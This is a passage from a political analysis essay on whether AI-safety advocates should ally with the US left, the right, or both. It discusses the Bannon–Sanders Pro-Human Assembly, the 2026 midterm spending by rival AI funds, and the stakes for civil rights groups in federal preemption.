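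National security is a less dependable reason. Bannon cites China when he calls for tighter control of American AI, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, cites China when he rejects a moratorium. A conservative who fears a Chinese lead may want companies both to guard their models better and to build them faster. The slogan "beat China" may be losing its appeal, though. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), said after the midterms that it had failed to resonate where the party needed it.

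### The same problem in reverse

If ties with the left can make AI risk look left-wing, ties with the right could make it look right-wing. That is unlikely to happen soon, because the president calls the danger a hoax, which makes Republicans who fear it dissenters in their own party. The American Conservative expects that by 2028 Republicans will want as much AI as possible and Democrats will be skeptical of it, and it considers the next year and a half decisive.

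The more immediate problem is the policies that particular allies want. Bannon has called for removing all Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories. That would exclude people because of their nationality, regardless of what they had done, so anyone who campaigns against discrimination would have to oppose it. It would also make a treaty with China harder to negotiate. An AI safety group can appear beside Bannon without endorsing this proposal, but it should expect to be asked whether it does.

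Most of the skeptics on the right are broadcasters, governors or senators in a minority within their party, so an alliance with them would do more to get conservatives to listen than to change policy. It may still be worthwhile, because research on climate opinion suggests that Republicans need to hear a warning from people on their own side.

### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

The Future of Life Institute has gone furthest in seeking allies on both the left and the right. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else would be there. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president, and MAGA commentators, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

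The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Other principles cover off switches, protection for children and legal liability for developers. Its endorsers include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America and Humans First.

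On September 15, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts, the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Nearly 300 people came to hear Sanders and then Bannon, along with clergy, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders warned that AI could escape human control. He promised a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently, and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would agree on a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon said "We're not doomers", but added that he would not give the companies carte blanche. He wanted to stop every exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China.

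Sanders and Bannon agreed that the industry was arrogant but disagreed about the remedy. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) notes that Bannon wanted to shut China out before turning to rules at home. This disagreement is too basic for staff to settle later, because Sanders' pause would require China's cooperation. The two men could support the same bill on American laboratories, but they could hardly support the same foreign policy.

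The assembly gave the kind of party cue that the climate research recommends, because Bannon's listeners and Sanders' voters each heard the warning from someone they trusted. Curi also quotes Sanders as saying that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, and Sanders' sharing the program with Bannon makes that claim easier to believe.

The main risk of separate ties is that each side finds out about the other and feels deceived, as readers of The Dossier's story about Humans First may have. The AI industry had the same problem when Leading the Future, a fund that opposes candidates who favor strict AI rules, hired a Republican and a Democratic operative to work with both parties. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that someone familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face". The fund's first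 two advertisements then praised a "Trump Conservative" in Texas and attacked Bores, a Democrat. But the fund kept supporting Democrats through a separate arm, so the White House's anger didn't end the strategy. Openness probably also reduces the risk. Anyone can look up who endorsed the declaration, so a hostile newsletter would have little to reveal.

### Whether partisan backing hurts a popular cause

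This caution assumes that a partisan who embraces a cause will repel the other side. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (Garrison, November 2026) challenges that assumption. Garrison argues that when a position is already popular and people already care about it, a politician who takes it up looks better without making the position look worse. AI safety groups should therefore, on this view, welcome partisan allies with big audiences and fund groups on the right as well as the left. The aim is to influence Trump, who may be the only person able to bring about a freeze on his own.

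Some of the examples concern Trump himself, who retreated on tariffs and on the federal immigration crackdown in Minneapolis after fierce criticism from Democrats, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. The tariff case is of limited use because that retreat pleased investors, whereas garrison admits that Trump would expect a freeze on AI to hurt the stock market. In Minneapolis he only had to stop doing something, but a freeze would require him to impose a restraint that he has publicly ridiculed.

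President Biden's border policy is a better example. Republicans attacked it, the public agreed with them, and Biden tightened the asylum rules in 2024 rather than moving toward a looser border. But this shows that a president may give way to popular criticism, and is little evidence of whether his party's voters became more sympathetic to the critics' cause.

The third example is the most relevant. When Sanders came out against Flock's license-plate cameras, many right-wing users of X replied that they disliked him but agreed. Similarly, in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who favors free markets was surprised to find himself sharing Sanders' alarm about AI. But these are people who chose to speak up, and conservatives put off by Sanders' support may have said nothing.

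There are counterexamples. Trump signed his tax and spending bill in 2025 even though polls found that most Americans opposed it and Democrats attacked it relentlessly. In 2013 around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal to expand checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The gun case supports half of garrison's claim, since Democrats' backing didn't make the policy unpopular. But it also shows that a popular policy may not become law, and AI safety groups want laws.

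Climate change looks like the largest counterexample, because warnings from Democrats seem to have made Republicans more skeptical. Garrison could answer that the argument covers only causes that are already popular and prominent. That would make it fairly convincing for audits or a duty to report accidents, since regulating AI companies is popular with both parties. It would be much less convincing for the freeze that garrison hopes Trump will impose, since a pause fell short of majority support on the right. No study has tested the argument on AI.

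### How AI's candidates did in November 2026

The midterms offered a rough test of whether candidates who campaigned on AI risk would suffer for it. Two political funds spent heavily on opposite sides. One was Public First (not the British polling firm of that name), whose donors include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other was Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

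| Fund | What it wants | Spending | Its candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter AI rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

The second fund's better record means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had said little about AI. It lost most of its competitive races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The industry's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, despite more than $4 million from committees linked to Leading the Future.

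The elections were also a poor test of either message. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a count by *The Intercept* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in places where nobody campaigned on AI. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that several of the Republicans backed by Public First lost, while the Democrats it backed did better. One would expect this in a good year for Democrats even if no voter had thought about AI.

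Bores, the candidate most closely identified with catastrophic risk, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, even though the electorate was sympathetic and Public First spent $15 million to help him, compared with the $8 million Leading the Future spent to defeat him. The victory led to protests by OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

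Public First, a fund created by people worried about AI catastrophe, helped Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, win seats in the House of Representatives. The Justice Department had called the Colorado law a product of far-left ideology, and Rutinel had made his record on AI central to his campaign. His victory shows that a candidate associated with the law could win in that district that year, but not that the law won him votes.

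The best news for AI safety on the right came from Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

A few mainstream politicians also raised extinction in their speeches. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, used his victory speech to attack technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their product might wipe out humanity. So Democrats evidently aren't embarrassed by the subject. But if most of the winners whom AI safety groups helped are Democrats, AI safety will look more Democratic in 2027 than it did in 2025. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

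### One demand or one agenda

People who argue about alliances often don't say which kind they mean. An alliance can be a coalition on one demand, where each group backs the same measure for its own reasons and stays free to oppose the others on everything else, or a merger, where each group takes on the others' causes and supporters have to accept them all.

In 2025, a coalition of senators who agreed on one demand voted 99–1 to preserve state AI laws. They had different reasons and didn't have to agree about racial bias or extinction. Sanders' data center bill is closer to a merger, because people worried about jobs or superintelligence have to accept a remedy designed mostly for people worried about electricity prices.

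Combining causes can be popular. In a survey experiment on American climate policy, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes found in 2020 that people liked climate packages more when these included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. This need not conflict with English and Kalla's finding that an added argument about race lost Republican support, because the climate packages added benefits that a voter could expect to enjoy, whereas English and Kalla added only a reason for the same policy. A duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination falls between the two. It would benefit anyone whom software might wrongly reject, but many people don't picture themselves in that group. For a federal bill, extra support helps little if it comes from people whose senators would have voted for it anyway.

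A coalition built around one demand suits the risk of losing control of AI better, since the demand can be short. People can agree that "companies must be able to shut down their agents" without sharing a theory of equality or a policy on China. Such a coalition is also easier to leave. If Bannon's next campaign is against Chinese researchers, the groups that joined him in demanding off switches can oppose him right away.

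### What fairness advocates would want in return

Civil rights groups have less reason to like this arrangement. None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, although they cover family, faith, privacy, addiction and whether a machine can be a legal person. That omission may have been necessary to get both Bannon and Progressive Democrats of America to support the declaration, but a civil rights lawyer could fairly ask why her cause was the one left out.

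Some of the principles would still help her clients. One is that nobody should be able to use AI as a shield against legal responsibility, a rule Connecticut has adopted for hiring. Others would let people correct their personal data and find out why a system harmed them. A woman marked down by hiring software could use all of these, and Bannon has endorsed them. They would not settle whether an employer is liable for a neutral rule with unequal effects, because they leave existing law on that question unchanged.

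A civil rights group that lends its members and lawyers to a bill on shutting down AI agents could reasonably ask for more than statements of principle in return. It might want AI safety groups to testify for a separate bill on hiring software, or to share what they find when they test models for bias. Testifying would lose them some Republican goodwill, but sharing test results would require almost no sacrifice, since the tests may also reveal wider misalignment, which safety groups already look for.

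The most important request concerns preemption. Congress may one day offer AI safety groups a strong federal law on the most powerful models, on the condition that it overrides every state AI law, including those on discrimination. The White House framework of March 2026 would have blocked state laws on both powerful models and discrimination, and a leading Democrat, Senator Maria Cantwell, signaled she was open to negotiating over it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would find such an offer very hard to refuse, and civil rights groups know this, so a promise to reject any deal would not be credible.

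AI safety groups could make a narrower pledge to oppose any federal law that overrides state rules on subjects the law does not itself regulate. Under that pledge, a federal law on frontier models could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Colorado's rules on hiring and lending would stand. Republicans who defend state authority could accept that, and nobody would have to put the two causes in one bill.
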